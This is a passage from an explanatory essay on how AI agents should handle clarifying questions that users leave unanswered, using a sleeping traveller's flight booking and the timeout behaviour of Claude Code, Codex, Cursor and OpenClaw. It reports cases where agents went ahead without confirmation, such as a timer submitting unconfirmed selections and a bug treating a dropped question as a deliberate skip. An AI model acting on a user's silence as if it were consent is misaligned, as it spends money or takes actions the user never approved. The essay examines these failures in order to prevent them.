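For the flight, the uncertain goal is whether B is right for this traveller. Compared with waiting until morning, buying B tonight saves the $60 traveller $70. It costs the $20 traveller $70 and the $100 traveller $50, an average of $60. The threshold is 60 / (60 + 70), or 46%. The agent estimates only a one-in-three chance that B is right, so by this rule it should wait.

When the agent can also ask, it has three options and needs two thresholds instead of one. Suppose it can ring the traveller at 1.30 a.m., and being woken costs them $20. If they always answer, the agent should let them sleep when the probability that B is right is below 29%, ring when it is between 29% and 67%, and buy B without asking when it is above 67%. If the probability is one in three, the call is only just worth making.

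If the traveller sleeps through half of these calls, the upper threshold drops from 67% to 53%. Under this rule, the less likely someone is to reply, the lower the threshold for acting without an answer. That is reasonable for opening a calendar, but the traveller's spending limit must not depend on this calculation.

When a program is unsure, Horvitz also recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. If LookOut couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. The flight agent could similarly prepare a page with the three flights and the passenger's details filled in.

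Withdrawing worked for LookOut because it offered help that nobody had requested. A user who ignored the offer was back where they started, and could still click LookOut's icon later. But the traveller requested a ticket, so if the agent withdraws, they wake up without one and B costs more. Horvitz doesn't report testing the time-out itself, so there is no evidence of how long a program should wait.

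### Ask during set-up

An agent doesn't need to interrupt users for answers it already has. In its design guidance, Microsoft suggests that a product that doesn't know a user's tastes can ask a few questions at the start, such as which films or cuisines they like. Microsoft recommends this only when other methods have failed. It advises designers to ask for as little as possible, consider making the questions optional, and let people proceed without finishing them. It also warns that such questions distract users from what they came to do, and that people may not see what they get in return for personal information.

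If the traveller had correctly answered "A or B?" during set-up, the agent could buy the better of those two flights before 2 a.m. The average total cost would be $1,027, slightly less than waiting for a complete answer in the morning, five hours too late. With the $50 noise scale used earlier, the average would be $1,036, slightly more than waiting.

Answers given at set-up go out of date. For example, a traveller who normally wants the cheapest flight may be going to a wedding this time. Someone who skips the questions still gets B. The $500 limit may be the most useful thing to ask about in advance, because the agent can guess what an hour is worth to the traveller but can't set its own spending limit.

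### State an assumption the user can correct

The agent can also replace the question with a statement: "I'm assuming you'd pay about $60 to save an hour, so I'll buy B at 1.45 a.m. unless you pick another flight." A traveller who is happy with B doesn't have to do anything.

OpenAI recommends a mixture of the two in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version, discussed in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, had a guideline called "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wanted the assistant to work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask where appropriate. It gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files because the assistant misunderstood.

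OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) adds that agents should fill in missing details while carefully controlling real-world side effects. In the flight example, the agent can assume a value for v but should be careful about buying a ticket. The wording may have changed since then, because OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update to the Spec in August, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) list another in October that covers human intent and oversight.

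Models may not follow a rule just because it is written down. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) tested models against their own developers' published rules and found that GPT-4.1 complied with OpenAI's in 79% of cases on average. That model is now old, and the judges were three language models, including GPT-4.1 itself. The judges sometimes read the rules too literally. For example, they marked answers down for explaining how to perform CPR because the rule called for generic advice. The result covers all of OpenAI's rules together, so it doesn't show how well models follow the one about clarifying questions.

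Stating an assumption protects users only if they read it in time. The sleeping traveller doesn't see the message, so the agent buys B at 1.45 a.m., just as it would have without sending one. Even someone who is awake may miss the assumption, since people who have answered an assistant's questions tend to check its work less. Putting the assumption in the first line, next to the button that changes it, would probably help.

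### Work on whatever doesn't depend on the answer

An assistant can do some of its work before the user answers a question. While the agent waits to hear which flight the traveller wants, it can check the baggage rules, fill in the passenger forms for all three flights and find out exactly when the fare rises. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) discusses this advantage of assistants that can act and learn at the same time.

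OpenAI's coding agent Codex now has a version of this. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes test builds from September in which a question appears as a small counter on the screen while the agent keeps working. The user can open the question, draft an answer, go back to something else and send the answer later. If they skip the question, the agent gets no reply. For runs with nobody present, Vaughan suggests telling the agent to take the most conservative interpretation instead of asking, and to leave a comment in the code where it did so.

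Doing the work that doesn't depend on the answer first reduces the delay that silence causes, and it helps most on long jobs with many independent parts. If a job takes ten hours and only the last hour depends on the answer, a user who replies after nine hours has lost no time. A flight booking leaves the agent much less to do while it waits. By midnight the agent has finished everything except the choice and the payment, and the fare still rises at 2 a.m. The preparation helps only if the traveller wakes shortly before then, say at 1.55, and can book with one tap.

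Continuing to work while waiting for an answer can also go wrong when the agent misjudges which work depends on that answer. A coding agent that keeps building before it hears which database to use may have to redo hours of work, or may come to treat its own guess as settled. Vaughan gives no figures on how often answers arrive too late to be useful.

### Leave something the user can undo

A hold was the best option for the sleeping traveller because it keeps every flight available at tonight's price. In Horvitz's threshold, a free hold makes c zero, so p* is zero and the agent should hold B however unsure it is. If the airline offers no holds but lets the traveller cancel for $20, p* is 20 / 90, or 22%. The agent's one-in-three probability is above that, so it should buy B tonight, whereas it should wait if the ticket is non-refundable.

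For programmers, the equivalent is saved copies of their files. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, its coding agent Claude Code takes snapshots of files by default in interactive sessions, so that users can restore them. Developers have to turn snapshots on themselves for non-interactive runs, even though mistakes are likely to go unnoticed longest there. Snapshots also can't undo actions outside the files, such as sending an email or booking a ticket.

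How reversible an action is also depends on when the user finds out about it. If the hold on B ends at 6 a.m. and the traveller wakes at 7, the hold doesn't help them. A 24-hour cancellation period is long enough for someone who reads the message at breakfast, but not for someone who spends two days in hospital. The agent should therefore choose the action that leaves the user the most time to correct it, and say when that time runs out. A refundable purchase still charges the card and uses up the balance, so the agent needs the same permission as for any other ticket.

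Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found in simulation that acting first often does better than asking when users can easily correct the result. An assistant can get most of that benefit by producing a draft, even when the final action is irreversible.

### Choose a better moment

The traveller was awake at 11 p.m. If the agent had looked up the fares in its first minute and asked at once, the traveller could have chosen their best flight and approved the payment before going to bed, for an average total cost of $1,010. Asking early protects against silence better than anything the agent can do at 1.30 a.m. For any long job, it is sensible to look quickly for likely questions at the start, while the user is still there.

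Grouping questions reduces interruptions. Suppose noticing a message costs the traveller $5 and answering each question in it costs $1. If the agent asks "A or B?" and follows up with "B or C?" only when the answer is B, the average cost is $10. If it puts both questions in one message, the cost is $7, although one traveller in three answers a second question unnecessarily. Adding more questions increases this waste and makes the form easier to put off.

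The other approach is to hold a question until the user is free. Horvitz timed how long people spent on an email before they opened the calendar. They spent more time on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut waited longer before making an offer when the message was longer. The study used only a few people, but the method is simple enough that any assistant could copy it by tracking when its own user tends to reply.

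Delaying a question does harm when there is a deadline. For the $60 traveller, sleeping until 7 a.m. costs $70 and a call costs $20, so the agent should call. It can't always wait for a convenient moment, but if it always asked immediately, it would wake people over trivial matters. It needs to account for when an answer stops being useful, which for a flight is often printed next to the fare.

### What current assistants do

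Coding agents offer the best evidence of how products handle unanswered questions, because their users often leave them running for hours. The table applies several agents' rules to the example of the sleeping traveller. The entries for Codex come from Vaughan and from *Codex Auto-Answers Questions* (Mercer, 2026), a guide on a software vendor's blog. The entry for Cursor, a code editor, comes from its staff's replies to a bug report, *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*. OpenClaw is an agent program with its own documentation.

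| Product | What happens if nobody answers | What the traveller would find at 7 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, by default | It waits | The question, and B at $550 |
| Claude Code, with the optional timer | After 60 seconds, 5 minutes or 10 minutes, it submits whatever options the user had selected | Flight A, if they had selected it but not confirmed |
| Codex, with a timed question (July 2026) | The program can choose an answer, after 60 seconds in users' reports | A flight that the program picked |
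| Codex, test builds (September 2026) | It keeps working and leaves the question open | Completed forms, and B at $550 |
| Cursor, from version 3.10 | It waits | The question, and B at $550 |
| OpenClaw | After a time limit, it tells the agent that the question failed | Whatever the agent does by default |

For a while, Anthropic's Claude Code continued automatically if nobody answered its questions before a timer ran out. Thariq, who maintains this feature, explained on the forum Hacker News that users had complained about questions blocking long jobs. Other users were alarmed that the agent went ahead without them. Anthropic made waiting the default again, and Thariq later apologised and said that the timer should have been opt-in from the start.

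Both groups had valid concerns. One person in the discussion described leaving a job to run for hours and coming back to find it had stopped at an early question. Another said the program had accepted an answer before they had reached the question.

Thariq hadn't intended the questions as a safety check, but some users had come to rely on them as one. Claude Code used the same dialog for questions about preferences, where a default is usually fine, and for questions that users treated as requests for permission, where it isn't, so one timer couldn't suit both. For some other dialogs, such as those Claude Code forwards to a remote device, Anthropic sets a deadline after which Claude Code takes no action, which is safer for permission requests. Mercer similarly advises letting Codex choose the narrowest option in read-only research, but making it stop and wait before it buys, deletes or sends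 anything.

Cursor's bug shows what happens when an agent can't tell silence from an answer. When the connection dropped, the program sent the agent the same message as for a deliberate skip, saying that the user had skipped the questions and that it should continue. In eight trials by the user who reported the bug, this happened after 18 minutes to more than three hours. On another night, it happened once after 44 seconds. It could even happen while the user was typing an answer.

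Cursor's staff confirmed the fault. An earlier fix had not worked for everyone, since a user of version 3.7.40 still saw questions time out (*askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*). The staff say that the agent keeps waiting from version 3.10 onward, and they chose not to add a separate message for time-outs. Waiting is enough as long as nothing else can end a question early, but OpenClaw's approach of reporting a failure is more robust because the report distinguishes an unanswered question from a decision.

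None of these companies seems to have published how often users leave an agent's questions unanswered, or what happens to their work when they do, so outsiders can't tell whether unanswered questions are rare or the norm.

### A test that a developer could run

Developers could find out whether their questions harm people who ignore them. Comparing users who ignored a question with users who were never asked can give a badly wrong answer, because people who ignore questions differ from users in general.

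In the earlier case, 20% of the $20 travellers, 50% of the $60 travellers and 80% of the $100 travellers ignore the question, and the assistant books B for everyone who does. The question costs these silent travellers nothing, since each gets the flight they would have got anyway. Their average total cost is $1,210, which is $160 more than the $1,050 average for travellers who were never asked, only because the silent travellers value their time more on average.

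A better test compares silent users with similar users:

1. Each time the assistant is about to ask a question, the developer's software picks at random whether to show it. If it doesn't, the assistant goes ahead with the best default it has.
2. The software records what it knew about the user just before that moment, such as the time of day, the device, the size of the job and how often they have replied in the past.
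3. Using the people who saw the question, the developer estimates how likely each kind of user is to stay silent.
4. The developer gives each person who didn't see the question a weight equal to that probability, so that this group resembles the silent one.
5. The developer compares the two groups on the price paid, the delay, and how many people later cancelled, complained or changed the result.

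With perfect weights, the never-asked travellers in the example would also average $1,210, and the test would correctly find no harm. If the agent had waited past 2 a.m. for an answer, the silent group would have had later bookings and higher fares.

The random choice in step 1 matters because assistants tend to ask about difficult jobs. Without it, the developer would be comparing difficult jobs with easy ones. Even with it, comparing everyone who saw the question with everyone who didn't can hide losses among users who don't answer. If half of users answer and gain $23 each while the other half don't answer and lose $10 each, the average user still gains $6.50.

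To detect a rise in cancellations from 10% to 12%, the test would need roughly 3,800 users in each group, and more when the weights are uneven. A test that large is feasible for a popular assistant but not for a small one.

Its main weakness is that the developer can't observe v. If two travellers look identical in the records but the one who values time more is more likely to stay silent, the weights will be slightly wrong. A developer can check for this by rerunning the agent for each silent user. The software starts a copy from the moment before the question, with the question removed and no ability to buy anything, and records which flight the copy would have booked and when. Because both runs are for the same person, differences between people don't affect the comparison. An agent may not behave identically twice, so the developer should run several copies. The copies can't reproduce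 the question's effect on the user, such as irritation at a message at 1.30 a.m., so the developer would still need the test on real users.
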